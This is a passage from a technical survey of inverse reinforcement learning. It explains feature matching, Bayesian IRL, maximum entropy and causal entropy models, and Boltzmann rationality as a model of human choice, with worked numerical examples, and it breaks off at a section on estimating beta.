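| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

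The learned policies reproduced all five styles, though sometimes only loosely. When the author tried to hit as many cars as possible, the car was in the right lane 47% of the time, compared with 58% under the learned policy. Arora and Doshi describe a later project in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used those preferences to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

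The weights in the table look sensible. They are negative for the drivers who avoided other cars, positive for those who aimed at them and almost zero for the one who ignored them. But Abbeel and Ng guarantee only performance, and they say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. This is because, in a simpler version of the algorithm, the weights equal the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the closest mixture of policies found so far. The weights therefore reflect how earlier policies differed from the expert, which need not be what the expert wants. If the machine mixes several policies, each is optimal for a different reward, and the mixture does not come from a single reward.

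A learner can match the expert's features and still behave differently. Suppose the expert spends half of every drive in each of two lanes. A learner that picks one lane at random before each drive and stays in it will, apart from discounting, have the same lane totals on average. The guarantee on the learner's return also depends on the designer's list of features. If the expert cares about something that isn't on the list, the learner's return can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest error in the reward.

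### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Abbeel and Ng did not require the expert to be optimal, but they had no model of how an expert makes mistakes. In Ng and Russell's inequalities, a single mistake can cancel any amount of other evidence. Suppose the cat chooses the windowsill four times and the basket once. An optimal cat would choose both only if it were indifferent between them, so the inequalities require w = b, and the penalty then sets both rewards to zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with demonstrators that change goals, such as a simulated snake chasing a target that reappears elsewhere after each catch. The linear program is likely to return zero when applied to the whole record, so they divided the record at each change of goal and fitted a separate reward to each part.

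Ramachandran and Amir instead allowed for mistakes in the behavioural model. They assumed that the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

They write α for the inverse temperature β and interpret it as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Their model applies the softmax rule to Q\*. It brought into IRL the *Boltzmann-rational policy*, named after a distribution in physics with the same exponential form. Unlike the soft values in Rust's bus model, Q\* assumes that every later choice will be optimal, so the demonstrator may err at any step but values each action as if it will never err again. Maximum-entropy methods, which followed a year later, apply the exponential to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

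Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the demonstrator is not exploring and that its policy does not change over time. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of its actions. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward given the record, called the *posterior*, is proportional to that product times the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the reward beforehand:

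P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R).

Wherever the cat starts, Q\* is 0.9(w − b) higher for going to the windowsill than for going to the basket. The table uses β = 1 and three candidates for the cat's preferences, all equally likely at first. It shows their probabilities updated on a record of four choices of the windowsill and one of the basket.

| Candidate | w − b | Chance of choosing the windowsill | Probability of the record | Posterior |
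|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the windowsill | 1 | 0.711 | 0.074 | 67% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 28% |
| Prefers the basket | −1 | 0.289 | 0.005 | 5% |

The trip to the basket counts against a preference for the windowsill but does not refute it. The observer can also estimate how strong the preference is from how often the cat makes each choice. If it chose the windowsill 60 times in 100, the best-fitting value of w − b would be 0.45, and at 90 times in 100 it would be 2.44. As in the three-action example, the observer must supply β and cannot learn the level of the rewards. Later work showed exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under noisy models.

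The posterior formula in Ramachandran and Amir's paper mistakenly treats the Z terms as a constant, although each depends on the reward through Q\*. Adding 100 to every reward raises every Q\*, and therefore exp(βQ\*), without changing any choice probability. If an observer with a uniform prior leaves Z out, the posterior favours rewards that are high everywhere, whatever the demonstrator did.

The prior replaces Ng and Russell's heuristics. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution when a few states are goals and the rest have low rewards. They present Ng and Russell's method as a special case, equivalent to taking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator is optimal and its whole policy is known. The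 logarithm of that prior falls in proportion to |R|, which matches Ng and Russell's simplicity penalty.

A single estimate of the reward can mislead when very different rewards fit the behaviour equally well. In one of their examples, the demonstrator keeps returning to a state that sometimes leads, by chance, to one of two others. The demonstrator may value that state, or it may be trying to reach one of the other two. The posterior assigns some probability to each of these explanations.

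With more than a few states, there are too many possible rewards to list as in the cat's table, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with the PolicyWalk algorithm. It starts from a random reward and computes the optimal policy. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior. If a change would lower the posterior to, say, a third of its value, it accepts the change with probability one third. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two posteriors, so the constant that makes the posterior add up to one cancels. Over a long walk, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

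Solving the MDP afresh at every step would be slow, so PolicyWalk first checks whether the old policy is still optimal for the new reward. If it isn't, a few updates usually repair it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that under a uniform prior the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states, but their proof requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. At a fixed β, this makes all actions almost equally likely, so the proof covers only cases in which the demonstrations hardly change the prior.

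A machine that has to act on these uncertain rewards can average them. For any fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals the return under the average reward. The policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore loses the least on average. For the cat, the average of w − b is 0.63, so a helper that has to put the cat somewhere should choose the windowsill.

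Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it found the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and policies that lost less return. Neither demonstrator was built to follow the softmax rule, so the method worked despite at least some errors in its behavioural model, although both demonstrators were reasonably competent. In simulated adventure games, a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards gave more accurate results than uniform or Gaussian priors.

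## Maximum entropy: behaviour as sampling from exp(R), 2008–2010

Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator applies the softmax rule at every step. A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it once, to whole trajectories. They started from Abbeel and Ng's result that a learner earns the same return as the demonstrator if their feature totals match, and asked which of the many matching behaviours to choose, without first assuming an exponential form.

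### From matched features to exp(R)

Their answer uses the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose the probability distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would favour some outcomes without evidence.

Suppose a driver has three routes home that differ only in the number of left turns across traffic: none, one or two. An observer knows only that the driver makes 0.425 left turns per trip on average. Many distributions over the routes have that average, including these three:

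| No left turns | One | Two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.75% | 0% | 21.25% | 0.52 |
| 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 0.68 |
| 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

The first two rule out a route that the driver may well use. The third has the most entropy of any distribution with this average. Its probabilities are the same as in the three-action softmax example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, as if each left turn reduced the driver's reward by one unit.

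This is no coincidence. Assume first that the environment is deterministic, so that each action always leads to the same next state. Let φ(τ) be the list of feature totals along trajectory τ, and μ the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The task is to choose probabilities P(τ) that maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to two constraints: the expected features Σ P(τ)φ(τ) must equal μ, and the probabilities must add up to one. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and sets the derivative of the whole expression to zero. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a list w, and a multiplier λ for the sum, the derivative with respect to P(τ) gives

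−log P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0.

Hence log P(τ) equals w·φ(τ) plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to one:

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·φ(τ)), summed over all trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng defined a return as a weighted sum of features. If we interpret the multipliers w as reward weights, then w·φ(τ) is the return R(τ), and the formula is the exp(R) distribution with β fixed at 1. For the driver, w is −1.

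The derivation does not fully justify this interpretation. It shows what an observer should predict from limited facts, and a multiplier measures how fast the maximum entropy changes as the required average changes. It does not show that drivers sample their routes from exp(R), or that w measures how much they dislike left turns. Both conclusions require the further assumption that the exp(R) distribution models drivers' behaviour.

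### Fitting the weights

The weights that satisfy the constraints also make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the recorded trajectories is

L(w) = w·μ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z is the model's expected feature totals, so the gradient of L is μ − Σ P(τ)φ(τ), or *observed features minus expected features*. If the driver makes fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. At w = 0, the three routes are equally likely, so the expected number of left turns is one per trip and the gradient is 0.425 − 1 = −0.575. Repeatedly adding the gradient to the weight gives −0.575, then −0.79, then −0.89, and the weight settles at −1.

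When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return applies. Abbeel and Ng usually needed a mixture of policies to get this guarantee, but Ziebart and colleagues get it with a single stochastic policy. L also has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. Every possible trajectory has some probability, so one bad demonstration only lowers L, whereas under Ng and Russell's inequalities it would rule out an otherwise good reward.

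The expected features are the hard part, because they involve a sum over all trajectories. With four actions at each step, there are already about a trillion trajectories of 20 steps. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the states twice:

1. *Backward.* Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(R) over all the ways of continuing from state s. Set Z to 1 at the destination and work back with Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), summed over actions, where s′ is the state to which a leads.
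2. *Action probabilities.* Compute P(a|s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).
3. *Forward.* Start from the initial state and use these probabilities to compute how often the agent can expect to visit each state.
4. *Features.* Multiply the visits by each state's features and add them up.

A driver can go from A to B on a direct road, with reward −2, or take a road to a fork, with reward −1. Two roads lead from the fork to B, each with reward −1. Computed backward from B, Z is 1 at B, 2e⁻¹ = 0.736 at the fork, and e⁻² + e⁻¹ × 0.736 = 0.406 at A. The driver therefore takes the direct road with probability 0.135/0.406, or one third, and the road to the fork with probability two thirds. Going forward from A, the driver reaches the fork on two thirds of trips and takes each of the two roads from it on one third of trips. All three routes have a total reward of −2, so they are equally likely. The computation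 grows with the number of states and steps instead of the number of trajectories.

Loops can break the calculation. If every junction offers three roads and each has a reward of −1, then each extra step multiplies the number of routes by 3 but divides the exp(R) of each by only e, or about 2.72. The total grows without limit, even though every road has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues note this possibility and show that it cannot happen at the best-fitting reward weights if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps. It can still happen at weights reached during the search.

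### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how people drive. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the data to a road map and split it into about 13,000 trips. They dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

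The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. Twenty-two features recorded a route's miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by type. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so they could fit one set of weights to trips with different destinations. To save time and limit loops, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

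They gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the real one. One competing model predicted the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for costs under which the demonstrated routes have a lower total cost than all others by a clear margin. The third was the Boltzmann-rational model that Ramachandran and Amir had used. The researchers tested both its most probable route and the lowest-cost route under its fitted costs.

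| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| exp(R) over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

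The exp(R) model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its lead in predicting the single best route was small, about one percentage point of distance over the next-best model. It did much better at assigning probabilities. Its log probability for the real route was 1.06 higher than the Boltzmann-rational model's, so if the logarithms are natural, it typically gave that route almost three times the probability.

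Adding better features helped more than using the better behavioural model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion in their 2009 paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with at least a 90% match rose to 61.0%. None of these tests shows whether the fitted costs are the drivers' own, because the researchers had no independent measure of what the drivers wanted.

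With a model that gives every route a probability, an observer can also infer a driver's destination from a partial trip. If the driver has gone from A to B, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of each candidate destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z(from B to the candidate) / Z(from A to the candidate). A destination therefore becomes more likely if the trip so far has brought the driver closer to it, and a driver who heads west is probably not going to the east side.

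Researchers still use the 2008 model in this way. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mixed 20 unlabelled trajectories from two simulated demonstrators, one that preferred walking on grass and one that preferred rocks. Their program estimated the probability that each trajectory came from each demonstrator, then used those probabilities to weight the observed-minus-expected gradient for each set of preferences. It also inferred which squares were forbidden, correctly identifying the water but wrongly including some harmless squares that neither demonstrator had happened to visit.

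### A gamble under exp(R)

In a road network, a turn always leads to the same street. When the environment is random, a trajectory depends on luck as well as on choice. Ziebart and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying exp(R) by the chance of the environment's own moves:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × Π p(s′|s, a).

The problem appears, for example, when a risky action gives a reward of +4 or −4 with equal chance and a safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action is the worse choice, because its average reward is 0. But its +4 trajectory has a weight of ½e⁴ = 27.30 and its −4 trajectory ½e⁻⁴ = 0.01, while the safe trajectory has a weight of e = 2.72. The model therefore assigns the risky action a probability of 27.31/30.03, or 91%. It also assigns a probability of 91% to the +4 outcome, which no policy can achieve, because even an agent that always takes the risky action gets +4 only half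 the time.

Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. If all the luck were settled in advance, the environment would be deterministic, so they could apply exp(R) for each possible outcome of the luck and then average over the outcomes. Because that average is usually too hard to compute, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same however the luck turns out. The second assumption is badly wrong in the gamble, where Z is 57.3 if the bet is going to win and 2.7 if it is going to lose.

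The exact average would also be wrong. It gives the gamble a probability of 48%, because it describes an agent that already knows the result and so bets 95% of the time when the bet will win and less than 1% of the time when it will lose. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) objected that models of this type assume all information is available from the start, whereas an agent in a random environment learns what happens only after it has acted.

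Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) derived the 2008 formula rigorously in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They minimised the KL divergence from the environment's natural dynamics, subject to matching the features, and obtained exp(R) times the probability of the environment's moves. The formula solves their problem exactly, but the problem allows the distribution to change the odds of the bet, which no real agent can do.

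Snoswell and colleagues also discovered that the published algorithm computes the expected features only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. In the gamble, the forward pass uses the true odds of the bet, so it predicts an average reward of 0.09, whereas the average under the exp(R) distribution is 3.73. They wrote an exact algorithm, which recovered rewards better in their experiments. It cannot help with the gamble, though, because no agent could produce the distribution it computes.

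In IRL, an observer who uses the exp(R) model can mistake ordinary caution for an extreme preference. Suppose a demonstrator takes the gamble 27% of the time, and the observer knows the stakes but not the value of the safe action. To explain so little gambling, the observer has to infer that the safe action is worth 4.3, more than the prize for winning, when it is actually worth 1.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example with higher stakes. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a slow but certain path, or take a shortcut with a 50% chance of a reward of −100. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the exp(R) model predicts it will prefer the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

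*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the treatment of random environments among the main theoretical drawbacks of the 2008 method. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the formula for random environments in their 2026 textbook. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the method with handling randomness in the environment, but the probabilities it assigns in such environments are biased towards gambles.

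### An agent that expects to be lucky

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains where this bias comes from by treating the choice of actions as inference. At each step, the agent passes an imaginary test of whether its behaviour is "optimal" with probability exp(r). (Subtracting a constant from every reward keeps this probability at or below one.) We then infer what the agent probably did, given that it passed every test. If it was equally likely to take any action beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives exactly the formula above, exp(R) times the chance of the environment's moves.

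Applied to the gamble, this means subtracting 4 from every payoff, so that winning is worth 0, losing −8 and playing safe −3. Winners always pass the test, losers almost never do, and safe players pass 5% of the time. About 500 of every 1,000 agents that gamble pass, compared with about 50 of every 1,000 that play safe. With equal numbers of each, gamblers make up 91% of those who pass. This is because the test selects for luck as well as for good choices, and not because gamblers are wiser.

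The same bias appears in the rule for valuing an action. With V as the soft value, inference gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

where E denotes the average over next states. If one possible outcome is very good, it dominates this average even when the others are terrible. For the gamble, Q comes to 3.31 instead of 0. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, derive the same rule and call it optimistic.

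In Levine's account, the rule describes an agent that assumes it can influence the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty that grows as the assumed odds move away from the true ones. The penalty for turning a fair bet into a near-certain win is about log 2, or 0.69, so the agent values the gamble at 4 − 0.69 = 3.31. To remove the bias, Levine fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy vary. The best policy then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions.

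### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had reached the same objective in 2010 by changing what they counted as entropy. As Gleave and Toyer show, the entropy of a trajectory has two parts: the unpredictability of the agent's actions and the unpredictability of the environment's responses. *Causal entropy* includes only the first:

H = expected value of −Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Each action depends only on what the agent has already seen. Including the second part would reward the agent for seeking out random events. In the gamble, it would add the bet's 0.69 of entropy to the value of the risky action.

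The maximum causal entropy policy has the most causal entropy of all the policies that match the demonstrator's features. As before, each feature gets a multiplier. The quantity to maximise becomes

causal entropy + w·(expected features − observed features).

For fixed weights w, the observed features are constant and w times the expected features is the expected return, so the objective is expected return plus entropy, up to a constant.

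The soft Bellman equations follow by working backward from the last step. There the agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)]. Define V = log Σ exp(Q(a)). Adding and subtracting V turns the expression into

V − KL divergence from π to the distribution exp(Q(a) − V).

The best policy reduces the divergence to zero. It is therefore π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), and with this policy the agent gets exactly V. One step earlier, V(s′) is thus the most the agent can expect from each next state, so the same argument applies again with

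Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

If entropy has weight 1/β instead of 1, the policy is exp(β(Q − V)) and V is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). Rust had derived the same equations from hidden shocks. They use the plain average of V(s′), whereas the optimistic rule used the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With the plain average, the gamble is worth 0 and the safe action 1, so the policy gambles with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Including the randomness of the bet in the entropy would raise this to 42%.

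In a deterministic environment without discounting, the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one. Its policy satisfies log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Summing this along a trajectory cancels every V except the first, which leaves log P(τ) = R(τ) − V(s₀). The step-by-step policy therefore samples whole trajectories in proportion to exp(R), with Z = exp(V(s₀)). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that the cancellation does not carry over unchanged to discounted rewards or random transitions.

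The gradient for fitting the weights is still observed minus expected features, and each round of fitting requires solving the soft Bellman equations once. Gleave and Toyer add that the rewards need not be linear in the features. An observer can fit any reward function by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, although the entropy argument no longer justifies the model when the reward is nonlinear.

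Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a forecaster has to predict each action from what has happened so far, and an opponent generates the actions using any policy that matches the observed feature averages. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action taken. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case average loss. This guarantee covers only prediction, and it holds whether or not the demonstrator cares about the listed features. The 2008 approach has no such guarantee in random environments.

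They tested the method on a simulated helicopter in random conditions. They generated five demonstrations of 100 time steps each by adding noise to a good hovering controller. A controller trained by maximum margin planning performed poorly, because no reward has an optimal flight that matches such imperfect demonstrations. The controller that was optimal for the maximum causal entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost function, and often better. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the method to taxi routes, pedestrians' movements indoors and multi-player games.

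### Three models that are easy to confuse

Papers on IRL often describe a demonstrator as "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann", and both terms could refer to any of three models. All three reduce to the softmax rule for a single choice with a certain outcome, but they differ when chance or later choices matter.

| Model | Formula | Takes the gamble | Goes left at the branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(R) over trajectories | P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)) × chance of the environment's moves | 91% | 10 times in 11 |
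| Maximum causal entropy policy | π(a∣s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)), with soft values | 27% | 10 times in 11 |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | π(a∣s) ∝ exp(βQ\*(s, a)) | 27% | half the time |

The last column refers to a choice in which going left leads to ten possible continuations and going right leads to one. Transitions are deterministic, and all eleven trajectories have the same total reward. Under exp(R), the eleven are equally likely, so the probability of going left is 10/11. The maximum causal entropy policy gives the same probability, because the soft value of ten equal continuations is (1/β) log 10 higher than that of one, which makes the odds 10 to 1 for any β. The Boltzmann-rational policy uses Q\*, the value of the best continuation, which is equal on both sides. It therefore goes left half the time, giving each of the ten left-hand trajectories a probability of 5% and the single right-hand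 one 50%.

Ziebart and colleagues considered this last result a defect. Researchers who label sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call it *label bias*. At each step, the Boltzmann-rational model divides probability only among trajectories that share the same earlier steps, so trajectories through heavily branching regions lose probability. On the trip from A to B, the model gives the direct road 50% and each of the other routes 25%, although all three have the same reward. On the way back, the driver chooses among all three roads at once, so each gets a third. A route's probability therefore depends on the direction of travel, even when its reward is the same both ways.

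Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the best trajectory may not even be the most likely one. If each of the ten left-hand trajectories is worth 0.1 more than the right-hand one, then with β = 1 the model gives each of them a probability of about 5% and the inferior one 47.5%. Under exp(R), each left-hand trajectory has a probability of 9.2% and the right-hand one 8.3%. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) repeats the objection as a reason to change the behavioural model in an earlier method that sorts demonstrations by goal. The 2009 paper also objects that fitting the Boltzmann-rational model can get stuck at a local maximum, and that the fitted policy may not match the demonstrator's reward.

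The exp(R) model avoids label bias by counting trajectories, but this creates the red and blue bus problem, in which duplicates of an option raise its total probability. Most drivers might plausibly go left if the ten continuations are different roads through town, but not if they are ten ways of changing lanes on the same road. Duplicates that appear after the choice don't affect the Boltzmann-rational model, but duplicates among the actions themselves do. Later versions that measure entropy relative to a reference policy let the designer decide how much the duplicates count.

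The choice between the models also depends on where the randomness in behaviour comes from. If the demonstrator has reasons that the observer cannot see, as in Rust's bus study, then having ten continuations is better than having one, because it is more likely that one of them will suit the demonstrator at the time. Soft values include this benefit, so the maximum causal entropy policy is the natural choice, and it also works in random environments. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the exp(R) distribution over trajectories is equivalent and simpler, and it also suits a demonstrator who picks a complete route before setting out. In a random environment, there is little reason to use the exp(R) distribution unless the demonstrator expects to be lucky.

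The Boltzmann-rational policy fits a demonstrator whose random actions are slips they do not plan for. For example, someone walking along a cliff path may sometimes stumble but choose a route as if they never will. A walker who follows the maximum causal entropy policy takes their own future randomness into account, so they keep further from the edge.

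## Boltzmann rationality as a model of people, 2009–2026

Most of the demonstrators that IRL researchers care about are people, so it matters whether people choose in this way. Researchers usually call the assumption that they do *Boltzmann rationality*, whichever of the three models they have in mind. Cognitive scientists first asked whether people assume something like it when they interpret one another.

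### How people infer each other's goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid had three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The volunteers were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

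The researchers then computed the same ratings with Bayes' theorem. They assumed that every step carries a penalty until the alien reaches its goal, and that the alien chooses moves by a softmax over their expected values. They compared four versions of this model that differ only in their assumptions about goals. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each version's results correlated with people's answers.

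| Assumption about the alien | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last rule hardly needs a theory of planning, yet it did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most of the animations had an obvious interpretation. The models' predictions differed when the alien walked around a wall that had a gap. After ten steps, its latest moves pointed equally towards A and B, but people rated A nearly twice as likely. An alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. The planning models reproduced this judgement because they compare the alien's path with the others it could have taken, whereas the simple rule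 rated A and B about equally.

The best-fitting β depended on the assumption about goals. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2 for the model in which goals can change. An observer who cannot explain a detour has to treat it as noise, so a low estimate of β may result from a gap in the observer's model rather than the demonstrator's carelessness.

The researchers designed the aliens' paths themselves, so these experiments tested how observers reason, not how people act. Baker and colleagues leave open how well people's intuitive model of action matches how they actually act, but suggest that the model may be a useful simplification, like everyday intuitions about how objects move.

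### Feedback as a choice

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about what a person wants. People also compare options, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as softmax choices. The observer has to specify the set C of options that the person could have chosen and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory of the robot. The probability of choosing option c is then

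P(c | R) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βR(ψ(c′))), summed over all options c′ in C.

If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. For a demonstration, C contains every possible trajectory and ψ maps each one to itself, which gives the exp(R) distribution in a deterministic environment. For a push on a robot's arm, C contains every push the person could have made, and ψ maps each push to the robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the arm's new position.

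In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, so C has two members. The formula becomes

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(first) − R(second)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The person picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time when β = 1 and their rewards differ by one unit.

The off switch is a less obvious case, in which the person chooses between pressing the switch and doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the robot completing its trajectory, and pressing the switch corresponds to the trajectory so far followed by standing still. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to knock over a vase. Finishing the room is worth 2, standing still is worth 0, and the robot considers it equally likely that breaking the vase reduces the reward by 5 or by nothing. With β = 1, the owner would press the switch with probability 95% if the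 vase matters and 12% if it doesn't. If the owner presses it, the robot should raise the probability that the vase matters from 50% to 89%.

If the owner does nothing, the same calculation lowers that probability to 5%. This is reasonable if the owner was watching, but badly wrong if the owner was in another room and couldn't intervene. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who never sees the set of options may misjudge those options and infer a worse reward.

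Jeon and colleagues justify the softmax with a version of the maximum-entropy argument. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues represent this as an average reward that falls short of the best by an amount ε. Of all the distributions with that average, the softmax has the most entropy, and each ε corresponds to one value of β. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 1 gives β = 0, or uniformly random choice.

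As with taxi routes, the argument concerns what an observer should assume, so it doesn't show that β stays the same from one choice to the next. If the rewards in the example were 20, 10 and 0 and the person still tolerated a shortfall of 0.42, β would fall to 0.32. If β stayed at 1, the person would make almost no mistakes at these higher stakes. The derivation gives no reason to prefer either account of human psychology.

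A robot that receives several kinds of feedback can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the choices are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in 25 × 25 grid worlds. Demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. The simulation assumed perfectly rational choices, so it doesn't show whether the order would be the same for people who make mistakes.

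### Discounting near-copies

To correct for the red bus and blue bus problem, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, amend the softmax by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of others like it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all trajectories).

The similarity of two trajectories is a bell-shaped function of the distance between their features. If no trajectory resembles any other, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. If several trajectories have identical features, they split the probability that one of them would have alone.

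To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 online volunteers to choose a path around an obstacle, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between equally long paths to the left and right, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same choice plus two more paths on the right. The softmax predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, whereas LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

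The second group had only 37 people, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The result is evidence against treating the three right-hand paths as unrelated options, but it can't show whether people ignore the copies completely or only partly. The volunteers also picked from a few drawn paths, which is easier than choosing from the continuous range of movements a robot has to interpret. Bobu and colleagues report more accurate inferences in simulations, and more robust ones when a robot arm learned from people's demonstrations.

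Predicting behaviour better does not necessarily change the inferred reward much. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed behaviour is under one reward than under another. The observed trajectory's similarity to others is the same under every reward, so it cancels from this ratio. Near-copies can affect the inference only through the partition function Z.

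For example, suppose one path leads left and ten nearly identical paths lead right, and the observer wants to know whether a person prefers left or right by one unit. The table compares the ordinary softmax with a model that counts the ten paths as one, both with β = 1.

| | Ordinary softmax | Copies counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left, if the person prefers left | 21% | 73% |
| Chance of going left, if the person prefers right | 3.5% | 27% |
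| Evidence for preferring left, if the person goes left | 6.0 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Evidence for preferring right, if the person goes right | 1.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

The ordinary softmax infers too much from a step to the left and almost nothing from a step to the right. But if the observer is inferring whether the person prefers to walk fast or slowly, and every path allows both, the copies multiply Z by the same factor under either reward. The two models then lead to exactly the same inference about speed, although they still predict different frequencies of going left.

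### Estimating β

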